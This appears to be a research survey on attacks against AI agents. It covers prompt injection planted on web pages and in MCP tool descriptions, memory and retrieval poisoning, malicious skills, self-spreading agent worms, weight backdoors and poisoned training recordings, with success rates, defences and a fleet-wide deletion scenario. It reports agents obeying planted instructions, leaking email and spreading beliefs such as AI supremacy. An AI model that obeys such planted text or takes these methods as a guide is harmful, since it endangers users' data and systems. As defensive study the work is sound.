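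Finally, a service can change after a security review. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard in which a service, called a server, supplies descriptions of its tools. The harness places these descriptions in the model's context, so whoever writes them controls part of what the model reads. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems, describes a "rug pull" in which a server passes review with harmless descriptions and its operator then replaces them with malicious ones. Current MCP software does not alert users to the change.

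In September 2025, the security company Koi found a malicious MCP tool for sending email that someone had published under the same name as a legitimate project. Fifteen versions worked as advertised, and developers recommended the tool to colleagues. The next version added one line of ordinary code that sent the attacker a copy of every email. This attack didn't depend on a model following instructions, but an attacker could also wait until developers trusted a tool before adding malicious instructions to its description.

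Users can check a server's version number for signs of change, and *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) uses version histories in the official MCP registry to measure how servers change over time. Some changes don't appear in those histories. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. From day 22 onward, the same seven tools gave different answers than at the start, though every server still reported its original version number. The changes may not have been malicious, but a user who approved those tools on the first day had no sign that they had changed.

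### How much planted text is already online

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, roughly half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on telling a model to ignore its instructions. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. More than half of the matches in Common Crawl were harmless, including tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The team confirmed 15,387 instances of prompt injection.

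Common Crawl supplied 12,075 of the planted instructions, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Instructions of this kind are therefore rare on the ordinary web, though the figure is a lower bound because the search could miss disguised wording, languages other than English, text inside images and anything a cloaking server withheld from the crawler.

Site operators had placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl instances on their own sites. People posting material such as job advertisements on someone else's platform accounted for 17.6%, and users writing comments or forum posts for 1.8%. Few of the instances the survey found therefore fit the common picture of an attacker slipping text onto an innocent website, and most didn't require anyone to break in or get past a moderator.

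About 70% of instances were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as headers, comments and structured data. Site operators had hidden many of the rest with tiny type, text in the background colour or similar methods. Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 instances as visible to a human visitor. Visible text was far more common in Unit 42's detections, where plain, readable text made up 37.8% of the delivery methods. The samples differ, since Unit 42 drew on its security telemetry and its list of delivery methods does not include headers. A defender who looks only for hidden text will miss some attacks.

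Most of the text was copied or barely varied. 54 templates covered 95% of the instances, and 99% of the instances were written to replace the model's task outright. The table shows the writers' apparent aims. An instance can have more than one, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
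| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

A later scan of headers found even fewer attempts. Andrews examined the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 archive. Of the 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI systems, 7,271 pointed to another resource, such as an llms.txt file. Only 30 sites attempted an injection. Khodayari and colleagues had counted more than 1,600 hosts with injections in headers, but most of the hosts in their collection came from Censys and Shodan, which also find machines that no other website links to and that an agent following search results would seldom visit. Signals Corps, the security company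 where Andrews works, then checked the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) reports that malicious cases in its repeated scans of Common Crawl rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the number of cases, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand. Most of the text its researchers found was crude, and they saw few signs that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods from published research.

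### Why page format matters

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the planted instructions the team had found. They chose 100 distinct instructions, each on a real page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. A trial counted as compliance if the model followed the planted instruction instead of summarising.

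| What the model received | Complied | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers attribute this to clues in the markup. HTML can show a model that a sentence is inside a comment or that the page's styling makes it invisible, which is a good reason to distrust it. Once a converter strips the markup, the sentence looks like any other part of the article.

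Part of the difference arose because HTML and full responses are long and overflowed some models' context, causing those trials to fail. Excluding the failed trials raises compliance only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for full responses. This correction is probably too small, because the small models that complied most often also failed most often. The snapshot gives a cleaner comparison, since few trials failed in that format and compliance was still less than a third of the plain-text rate. But a snapshot of the displayed page may also omit hidden text altogether.

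Converting a page to plain text normally removes headers and comments, so some of the 100 planted instructions presumably never reached the models in that format. If so, the models obeyed more than 3.9% of the instructions that did reach them. In the formula, conversion to plain text lowers the chance that an instruction survives and raises the chance that the model obeys it if it does. A harness designer could avoid this trade-off by removing hidden content first and marking the remaining text as coming from a web page.

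Small models were the most vulnerable, with 8.0% compliance on plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Closed commercial models pointed out the planted instruction in about a quarter of all trials, while small models did so in about a twentieth. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as an injection but still followed it.

These trials measured how often the models obeyed instructions in one simple task, without tools. The rates could be higher or lower for an agent that is shopping or repairing software.

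### Protests, jokes and fraud

Most of these injections seem to be pranks, protests or experiments, so it would be wrong to count all 15,387 instances as criminal attacks. Of the 30 sites with injections in their headers, Andrews classified 22 as pranks. Many of the instructions in the larger survey came from people who didn't want AI companies to collect their writing, and requests for nonsense far outnumbered attempts to steal anything. Google's researchers likewise thought that most people who wrote injections were experimenting or joking.

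However, the author's intentions matter less once an agent can act. Unit 42 classified 14.2% of the intents it detected as data destruction, and one of its examples is a hidden instruction on a website for the reader to delete its database. The person who wrote it may have been annoyed by web crawlers and expected nothing to happen, but an agent with database access and poor judgement could still follow it. Pranks also show that planted text can reach an agent, and a fraudster can use the same header or hidden text element.

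Some fraudsters already build websites aimed at AI agents. Zscaler linked the fake documentation site to ten code repositories under one account, each promoting a similar site. Unit 42 also detected one of these sites, which sells running shoes. A second campaign used hidden text to present a fake site as the official site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. When Zscaler asked 26 models which sites were trustworthy, GPT-5.4 classed the fake DeBank site as trustworthy in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in another. No model did so when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site for comparison.

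There is good evidence of criminal intent, but nobody has shown that a real agent paid the licence scam. The scam's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but the payments were larger than the site requested and may have come from earlier frauds. Unit 42 also found a scam advertisement with 24 injection attempts on one page, apparently meant to get past an AI system that reviews adverts. It knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed reviewer.

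### Crude text and carefully designed text

Text that researchers design as an attack works much better than text found online. Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment in which Verma and Yadav added hostile instructions to the HTML of 280 web pages, which changed 15% to 29% of summaries, depending on the model. Khodayari's team also tested summaries, but with instructions found online, and models that received HTML complied about 1% of the time. The gap is wide, although the two experiments used different models and definitions of success. In WASP, a test of agents that use websites, simple instructions written by people diverted agents at least partly in up to 86% of scenarios, but the agents completed the attacker's whole goal much less often. Other researchers have used optimisation to find strings that reliably make web agents click adverts or give away login details.

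The low compliance rates in the wild are therefore due more to how people write the planted text than to the models' resistance. Most of these writers copied a familiar phrase and never tested it. An attacker who used methods from published research could succeed more often against the same models. A developer who tests an agent only on text collected from the web will probably overestimate its safety.

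Laboratory figures are likely to overstate how often attacks would succeed on the open web. Experimenters put the hostile text in front of the agent, so the agent is certain to encounter it. They may also know which model they are attacking and have time to refine the text. An attacker on the open web has to guess which model the agent uses, what software converts the page for it, and what permissions it has.

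Tests of recent models suggest that crude injections now fail most of the time. In June 2026, Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* gave twelve consumer assistants a product page with a hidden instruction and asked an innocent question about the product. One assistant obeyed and three warned the user. In October 2026, Andrews tested Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku in the coding harness Claude Code, using instructions hidden in headers. None of the models acted on them by default. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of a browser agent, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its safeguards and 11.2% with them. Those attacks were different from the ones in the 2026 tests, so the figures don't measure how much the models have improved.

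Andrews then changed only the user's prompt, telling the models to follow the site's directions. They followed the hidden instructions in 7 of 9 runs. A user could easily write such a prompt when asking an agent to install software by following its documentation, and the attacker would not need a better injection.

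## How planted text becomes a lasting instruction in an agent's memory or settings

When an agent saves text that an attacker planted on a page, the attack can succeed in any later session that loads the text, even after the page has gone offline. Saving also hides where the text came from. There is some reason to distrust a sentence on an unfamiliar website, but a note in the agent's memory looks like something the user once said.

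### Write, retrieve, use

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call this attack sleeper memory poisoning. They describe an assistant with a store of memories, $\mathcal{M}$, and three operations: $W$ writes new memories, $R$ retrieves those that seem relevant, and $G$ generates a response. In one session, the user's input $U$ consists of a question $q$ and some attached material $d$, such as a web page or an email. The store then grows:

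$$
\mathcal{M}' = \mathcal{M} \cup W(U, \mathcal{M})
$$

In a later session the user gives a new input, $U'$. The response $y$ depends on that input and on whatever the system retrieves:

$$
y = G\big(U', R(U', \mathcal{M}')\big)
$$

The attacker controls only text inside $d$, and $d$ doesn't appear in the second formula, so planted text can affect the later response only through $\mathcal{M}'$. In the bill-paying example, $W$ saves the false note about the supplier's bank, $R$ finds it when a payment is due, and $G$ sends the money to the wrong account.

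As with planted web pages, success is a product, here of three values that are each 1 or 0:

$$
I_{\text{success}} = I_{\text{written}} \cdot I_{\text{retrieved}} \cdot I_{\text{used}}
$$

Some products give the model a tool for saving memories, while others use a memory manager, a separate program that reads the conversation and decides what to keep. The manager in these experiments received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, not the attached document, so text planted in the document reached the manager only if the reply repeated it.

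### How often the attack worked

Pulipaka's team built 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory for the attacker to plant. The documents came from 15 sources, including news, court cases, patents and code. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned behaviour, such as a product preference, a political belief or an invented illness. In the other 200, it called for an action, such as sending backups to the attacker's storage. The researchers reused one piece of attack text, inserting a different memory each time. They developed the wording with the help of two language models, one proposing versions and the other criticising the failures.

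They then tried to plant these memories in six models. For the later stages, they put 400 of the memories directly into the store and began a new session without the document. Half of the new tasks were related to the planted memory. The action tasks ran in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw, an open-source, self-hosted agent.

The table shows results for models that saved memories with their own tool. The last two columns cover action goals on related tasks, where a separate model chose which memories to retrieve.

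| Model | Saved, behaviour goals | Saved, action goals | Used once retrieved | Whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% | Not reported |

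The whole attack succeeds less often than any single stage because each later stage's rate counts only the cases that passed the previous stage. On the 100 related action tasks, GPT-5.4 saved the memory 81.0% of the time, a lower rate than on the full set. The system retrieved 90.1% of those memories, and the model acted on 86.3% of the retrieved ones. Multiplying the three rates gives 63%. The rate for a single stage can therefore overstate how often the whole attack works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used planted memories in 60% of cases when the researchers put them in its store, but the whole attack succeeded only 3% of the time because the model rarely saved one itself.

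Saving memories through a separate manager lowered most of the rates, for example from 91.5% to 46.5% for GPT-5.5 on action goals. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 and Kimi saved more than 95% of planted facts when the text included an explicit request to save them, but fewer than 10% when it included only a hint.

Retrieval worked much like a trigger, returning 94% to 98% of action memories for related tasks and 13% to 18% for unrelated ones. Another common search method always returns the memories worded most like the request, even when none is a close match. It retrieved at least 98% of action memories for unrelated tasks. Some products, including ChatGPT and OpenClaw, put every memory into the context, so a planted memory is always present and whether it stays dormant depends entirely on the model.

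### A different harness, a different result

The same model could save a planted memory almost every time in one company's software and almost never in another's. Pulipaka and colleagues ran three models in imitations of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google assistants, using 100 of the document-memory pairs. Each imitation had its own system prompt, memory tool and way of presenting attachments. The table shows how often the models saved the planted memory.

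| Model | OpenAI-style harness | Anthropic-style harness | Google-style harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

Claude's good results therefore depend largely, but not entirely, on its harness. In the OpenAI-style harness, Claude saved 56% of action memories, while the other two models saved at least 94%. Because the researchers changed every part of the harness at once, we can't tell from this test which part protects the model.

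The imitations relied partly on leaked or inferred system prompts, so the team also tried 25 attacks on each company's real website. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory 24 times, Kimi 22 times and Gemini 16 times. The results confirm that the laboratory set-up was realistic, but they can't be used to estimate how often a new attack would succeed, because all of these attacks had already worked on the same model in the laboratory.

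### Defences and adapted attacks

A short warning in the system prompt against saving memories from outside content did little to protect the most vulnerable models. GPT-5.5 still saved 94.6% of the behaviour memories. A longer warning, which an optimisation program had refined over many rounds, cut the rate to 6.2% or less on all six models. The researchers then adapted the attack text to a defended prompt. The attack's success rate against the longer warning rose from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi, from 1.2% to 15.2% on GPT-5.5 and from 0.4% to more than 20% on DeepSeek. It stayed at zero on Claude and Gemini.

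Another defence puts markers around the attached document and reminds the model that its contents are untrusted. GPT-5.4 still saved 69.6% of the behaviour memories, and 84.0% under the adapted attack. Kimi saved only 3.2% under the adapted attack, but this rose to as much as 61% in a follow-up test when the researchers moved the planted text elsewhere in the document.

Under the two warnings, all the models still saved a memory in response to at least 98.6% of direct requests to remember something. These requests had no attachments, so the test doesn't show whether a model given these warnings would still save something from a document when a user asked it to.

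The team also used other models to scan documents before the assistant read them. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, flagged nearly every poisoned document, located the planted text in more than 95% of them and raised no false alarms. A scanner that locates the text can remove it and pass the rest of the document to the assistant. The test used 20 fixed templates, so an attacker who designs text to fool the scanner might succeed more often.

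Finally, the researchers looked for signs of the attack inside the models. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to use these numbers to tell two kinds of input apart. The researchers trained probes on 125 documents, with and without planted text, and measured them by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random document with planted text higher than a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best single-layer probes scored 0.93 to 0.99. Probes need access to activations, so the researchers ran them on six smaller open models rather than the six they had attacked.

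These probes may be detecting the planted request rather than the model's decision to obey it. One of the six models, GPT-OSS-20B, never saved a planted memory in 250 trials, yet a probe on it still separated poisoned documents from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Such a probe is good enough for blocking suspicious documents, but it wouldn't show which attacks were about to succeed.

### Shared document stores and newer models

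Organisations often connect agents to a retrieval database, a searchable store of company documents. Attacks on such databases predate the work on assistant memory. AgentPoison, published in 2024, poisoned agents' memories or knowledge bases, but the attacker needed direct access to them. In later attacks, the attacker only has to get a document into the store.

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested this route in October 2026 on 29 model versions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Since the May study, all three companies have replaced the models it covered with newer ones, and Leong's tests include one of these, GPT-5.6-sol. In the first of four sessions, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules and save them. The database contained a fake rule to send the attacker copies of outgoing email. In the fourth session, after two unrelated ones, the user asked the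 agent to review its saved policies and draft an email about a project.

Seven of the 29 versions sent the email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs. The set-up favoured the attacker because the user had asked the agent to save rules and the database held only three documents, two of them malicious. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly didn't save the fake rule.

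GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent anything to the attacker in 40 runs each, but the user had asked only for a draft, and these models hardly sent any email at all. The stored rule took effect when Leong changed the last request to ask for the email to be sent. GPT-5.4 then leaked the email in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Haiku in 6 of 20.

Leong also removed the tool that reads saved memories back, which stopped the attack on eight of nine open models in the main test. In a further test, three other models found the original document in the database again and followed it in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. Blocking or cleaning an agent's memory may achieve little while the agent can still read the source.

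### Startup files

An agent loads the rules in its startup file without having to search for them, and the model treats them as coming from the operator. OpenClaw lets the agent edit this file. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw typically runs with the same privileges as the user and doesn't sandbox its main session by default.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw on an isolated network. An infected agent tried to persuade another to copy a rule into its startup file, through a web page, a skill or a direct message. The infected agent had up to three attempts per trial, each of up to eight conversational turns. A trial succeeded only if the second agent saved the rule, carried out the payload after a restart and then passed the rule on. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models. Counting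 only first attempts, the success rate averaged 46% and ranged from 22% to 62% by model. Skills worked best, with an 82% success rate when all attempts were counted.

The researchers restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 further trials, and the rule was still in the file at the end of every trial. The agents carried out the payload after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how the rule had arrived. The rule also spread from agent to agent without further help, for an average of 4.8 out of five possible steps through skills and 3.0 through messages, which the agents gradually weakened by paraphrasing.

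The most specific written warning reduced the attack's success rate on four of the models from 65% to 37%. Restricting the commands that agents could run stopped every payload, but agents still saved the rule in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. An operator who watched only for harmful commands would have missed this. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated space whose contents disappear after the session, reduced the rates of all three stages to zero because the rule never reached the real file. The sandbox would presumably block legitimate edits too.

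OpenClaw already includes this sandbox. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 readable configuration files on GitHub and found that none enabled it. Many of the files were templates or backups, so the sample can't show how all OpenClaw users configure their agents.

The harness's design also affected the success rate. Hermes Agent, a separate framework, scans skills on installation and loads their full text only when a task needs it. An attack adapted to Hermes Agent succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

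### Skills in public registries

Users install skills deliberately, so an attacker who publishes one doesn't have to get an agent to save anything. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. A scan for suspicious patterns left 4,287 candidates. The team ran each one in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys as bait, then reviewed those that misbehaved. They confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 600 of the skills collected, and found that a single actor had published more than half of these. The registries removed all 157.

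Of the 632 problems the researchers found in these skills, 84.2% were in the plain-language instruction files and 8.5% were in program code, so a conventional malware scanner would have missed much of the harmful material.

The count of 157 malicious skills is a minimum, in large part because Liu and colleagues tested each skill for only 60 seconds, and dormant triggers may not fire in that time. In a sample of 413 candidates that had passed the test, they judged that 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't fired. At that rate, about 3,850 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates would contain such triggers. An unfired trigger isn't proof of malice, so the true number of malicious skills could be anywhere from a few hundred to several thousand.

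Later counts are higher. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills across seven registries, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 from ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco estimate that one campaign had planted more than 800 in ClawHub, roughly a fifth of the registry. Most of these skills are probably ordinary malware rather than dormant triggers. In 86.3% of the *MalSkillBench* cases, the skill included an instruction for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first, which is an old way to deliver malware. A smaller number rewrote the agent's description of its own identity and goals, which is much closer to a stored implant.

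### Compared with a backdoor in the weights

A note in an agent's memory and a backdoor in a model's weights can divert the same invoice under the same condition. But the note belongs to the user or the agent's operator, who can open the memory store and read it in ordinary language. A model company's customers can't open the weights, and even the company can't read a rule in them as text.

A weight backdoor affects everyone who uses that model, while a poisoned memory affects one user or the group that shares the memory store. A poisoned skill affects everyone who installs it, whichever models they use.

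Switching to a clean model removes a weight backdoor, but Matsuoka points out that it does not remove a malicious skill. A new model might even act on a stored rule that the old one had ignored. In Leong's tests, GPT-5 sent the email to the attacker in one run out of ten, and GPT-5.1 did so in all ten. Nobody has yet shown this happening when a user upgrades, but an operator who changes models has good reason to check the memory first.

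Deleting the note should end the attack if no copy remains elsewhere, but Pulipaka and colleagues did not systematically test deletion or user review as defences. Deletion would not be enough against the hybrid attack in *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026), in which a backdoor trained into the model's weights uses the agent's memory file to track its progress across several sessions. Clearing the file would erase that progress, but the backdoor would remain and could restart the attack.

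## How the two kinds combine and reach many agents at once

An attack can also combine a backdoor in a model's weights with text in the content an agent reads. The text can supply the signal that activates the backdoor, or it can corrupt the recordings a developer uses to train a new agent. It might also end up in the web data used to train a later model, though that is still conjecture. Any of these combinations is more dangerous when many agents share the same backdoor, because one signal can then activate it in all of them.

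### A signal left where an agent will read it

In *BadAgent*, one of the triggers was an element on a web page that made the poisoned agent click a malicious button or buy a product the attacker chose. Matsuoka reports that the paper's attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time and that clean inputs never activated them. However, the researchers poisoned half of the fine-tuning data in their main experiments, far more than most outsiders could.

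The trigger can look harmless. One experiment in *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used an invisible block of bland prose about website accessibility. A filter that searches web pages for hostile instructions would find none in that text, because the instruction is in the model's weights.

A backdoored agent can also receive further guidance from an attacker's server. Matsuoka describes an experiment by Zhang and Pei (2026), who trained three open models to react to ordinary combinations of words. When such a combination appeared, the agent read its session memory and sent the contents to the server, disguised as a routine search request. The server replied with relevant-looking material that contained subtle cues for the agent to gather more. In tests on invented user profiles, the triggers worked more than 94% of the time.

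### Recordings that train the next agent

Developers often train agents on recordings. A strong model, the teacher, performs tasks with a browser or other tools while software records what it reads and does. A cheaper model, the student, then learns to imitate the recordings.

Boisvert and colleagues tested three threat models, which differ in where the attacker interferes. In the first, direct poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the recordings. In the second, the attacker publishes a backdoored model, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data. In the third, environment poisoning, the attacker controls only a tool or web page that the teacher uses during recording.

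The researchers used the benchmarks τ-bench, which gives an agent customer-service tasks (here for a shop and an airline), and WebArena, which gives it tasks on websites. The payload was a call that sent the user's personal details or goal to the attacker's server. The table shows the share of tasks in which the student made that call. The student attempted each task once per run.

| Threat model | τ-bench | WebArena |
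|---|---|---|
| Direct poisoning | 97.1% with 100 poisoned samples | 99.1% with 454 poisoned samples |
| Backdoored base model, after clean fine-tuning | Above 90% | 100% |
| Environment poisoning | 100% with 200 poisoned samples | 91.7% with 1,242 poisoned samples |

Direct poisoning had a sharp threshold on τ-bench. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned samples among roughly 4,000, worked about 1% of the time with 80, and worked almost always with 100. With 200 poisoned samples, it succeeded in 47% of tasks on a 3-billion-parameter model and in more than 99% on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model also leaked data in 82% of airline tasks, although all of its poisoned samples came from retail tasks.

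As in the pretraining experiments by Hu's team, ordinary language worked better as a trigger than a random string. When 5% of the WebArena samples were poisoned, a passage of normal prose activated the payload in 98.2% of tasks, while a random string of the same length activated it in 8.4%.

The second threat model is a severe test of clean fine-tuning, because the base models were trained on data that was 25% or 50% poisoned. An attacker who publishes a model can choose any proportion, so the test is still realistic.

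Environment poisoning combines the two kinds of dormant trigger. On τ-bench, the attacker put an instruction into the output of a tool that appeared to log compliance checks. On WebArena, the instruction was in an invisible page element. The teacher obeyed the instruction, and the recording captured both. On WebArena, one model then labelled each recording with a plausible goal, and another discarded recordings that made little sense. Even so, 1,242 poisoned samples entered a dataset of about 54,000 that the attacker never had access to.

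The researchers asked whether this was just prompt injection, since they activated the student with the same text that had worked on the teacher. Before fine-tuning, the student followed that text in 17% of τ-bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks, compared with 100% and 91.7% afterwards. The injection had therefore changed what the student learned. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of learning to use a browser. The WebArena student completed only 0.6% of its tasks before fine-tuning and 16.3% afterwards, so it may have become better at following instructions in general. A student trained on clean recordings would have been a fairer comparison.

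A developer might see the poisoned agent as a success because it did its ordinary tasks better than the untrained one. Screening the recordings helped only in part. The best of four screening models caught 69.3% of the poisoned WebArena samples without flagging any clean ones. That would leave about 380 poisoned samples, while direct poisoning first had an effect at 225 and almost always worked at 454. On τ-bench, the best model caught 20.8% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged half of the clean ones.

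None of these students were trained with reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues expect reinforcement learning would not remove the backdoor, because it usually rewards an agent for finishing the task, and the poisoned agents do finish it. Experiments by Hu's team fit that expectation, since reinforcement learning lowered most success rates only slightly.

### Planted text in a later training corpus

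The text that attackers now aim at agents could also enter the pretraining data of later models and plant triggers in them. Researchers have demonstrated several of the necessary steps separately. Common Crawl already contains thousands of planted instructions, some poisoned comments survive a developer's filters, and documents in a pretraining corpus can teach a model to produce a harmful command. Whether the whole sequence has happened, or soon will, is conjecture.

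There are good reasons to doubt it. Most planted instructions appear on the page without any response, so a model trained on the page learns that such instructions exist, whereas Boisvert's student model was also trained on examples of an agent obeying them. Text extraction would also normally remove many of the instructions Khodayari's team surveyed, and duplicate filters should remove many of the rest.

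Fake documentation is a more plausible candidate. The licence scam's website resembles the declarations in the pretraining experiments, and a model trained on enough such pages might recommend the licence without visiting the site. But the scam appears far too small for that, given how many declarations those experiments needed.

### Three routes to a whole population

Matsuoka's paper analyses a scenario named after Order 66 in Star Wars. In the films, a trusted army carries hidden implants, and an openly transmitted order turns it against its commanders. In the AI version, many agents carry a dormant rule to delete every file, repository and backup they have credentials to access.

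Six conditions have to hold in every version. The implant must exist, it must survive until someone needs it, and a trigger must activate it. The agent must also have the authority to act and something important within reach, and the defenders must fail to contain the damage and recover. Matsuoka groups these conditions as *C* and adds three routes by which the attack could reach a large population:

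$$
Q_{\text{release}} = C \land R_I \land R_T, \qquad
Q_{\text{seed}} = C \land R_S \land R_T, \qquad
Q_{\text{worm}} = C \land R_P
$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". In the first route, many agents receive the implant through a shared release, such as a popular model or skill (*R<sub>I</sub>*), and a trigger later reaches them (*R<sub>T</sub>*). In the second, the agents are clean on release and pick up the rule afterwards, for instance from a shared memory service (*R<sub>S</sub>*). They also need a trigger. In the third, agents pass the attack to each other (*R<sub>P</sub>*). The *R* terms are yes-or-no conditions, not probabilities to multiply. A defence against one route can leave the others open.

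In July 2025, an attacker modified an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, adding an instruction to delete local files and cloud resources. Matsuoka notes that a syntax error kept the malicious code from running.

Unlike the second route, the third doesn't depend on memory or documents that many agents share, and *AgentWorm* has demonstrated it in the laboratory. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a subtler version in which agents spread an idea by persuasion. They put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them a belief to spread by direct message. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end.

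A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely. When the first agent could contact only one teammate, the belief seldom got past that teammate. A short warning made agents almost immune, but written warnings gave only partial protection in *AgentWorm*, possibly because *AgentWorm* asked agents to change a file, which can look like ordinary work, rather than adopt a cause.

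According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that it had also found self-replicating injections, which simulated agents had copied into their own emails and files. It saw no effect outside the simulation.

### When two groups infect each other

An attack dies out if each compromised agent infects, on average, fewer than one new agent before somebody removes it. Matsuoka shows how this test can mislead an operator who applies it separately to each group of agents.

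The example has two classes. Networked agents, *N*, can write messages and shared files. More isolated agents, *S*, use some of what the networked agents produce. The matrix gives the average number of new infections, with the source in the rows and the destination in the columns, both in the order *N*, *S*:

$$
B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}
$$

Each compromised *N* agent infects, on average, 0.75 other *N* agents and 0.40 *S* agents, while each compromised *S* agent infects 0.55 *N* agents and 0.45 other *S* agents. Both within-class rates are below one, so an outbreak confined to either class would die out. For example, 100 compromised *N* agents would infect 75 more *N* agents, those would infect about 56, and so on towards zero.

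With both classes connected, the same hundred agents infect 75 *N* agents and 40 *S* agents, or 115 in total. The next two generations contain about 126 and 138. The growth per generation settles at the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is its spectral radius:

$$
\rho(B) = \frac{(0.75 + 0.45) + \sqrt{(0.75 - 0.45)^2 + 4(0.40)(0.55)}}{2} \approx 1.092
$$

Following one compromised *N* agent around the loop shows why. Spread within its class raises the count to four, including the first, because $1/(1-0.75) = 4$. These four infect 1.6 *S* agents, and spread within that class raises the count to about 2.9. Those 2.9 then infect 1.6 new *N* agents. Each trip around the loop turns one compromised *N* agent into 1.6, so the outbreak grows.

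Matsuoka's controlled case isolates messages, quarantines imported files, locks startup settings and removes compromised agents faster:

$$
B_{\text{controlled}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.35 & 0.08 \\ 0.10 & 0.12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho \approx 0.381
$$

A hundred compromised *N* agents now lead to 43 new infections, then 17, then 6.

Matsuoka invented all eight inputs to illustrate the method, so 1.092 and 0.381 are not estimates of real risk. An operator could notice the danger more simply by counting every agent that an *N* agent infects, since 0.75 and 0.40 add up to 1.15. The calculation assumes that there are always plenty of uninfected agents and that compromised agents act independently, but real fleets share models and credentials, and their defenders react. To replace the invented inputs, researchers would have to measure how often agents of each class make contact, how long they stay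 compromised, and how often the attack arrives, works and persists.

### One trigger, many failures

A trigger in a shared release can reach a whole fleet of agents without spreading from one to another. The agents' failures are then correlated, so if one agent fails, others are more likely to fail too.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent, the company should expect about ten, and the chance of thirty or more is below one in a million. Now suppose instead that all the agents share a backdoor that always works, and there is a 1% chance that someone broadcasts the trigger. The expected number of failures is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

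If *n* agents each fail with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between any two agents' failures, the variance in the number of failures, *F*, is:

$$
\operatorname{Var}(F) = np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)r]
$$

In this example, the standard deviation is about 3 when *r* is 0, 32 when *r* is 0.1, and 99 when *r* is 1. Even a weak correlation makes a very bad year much more likely, though the average doesn't change.

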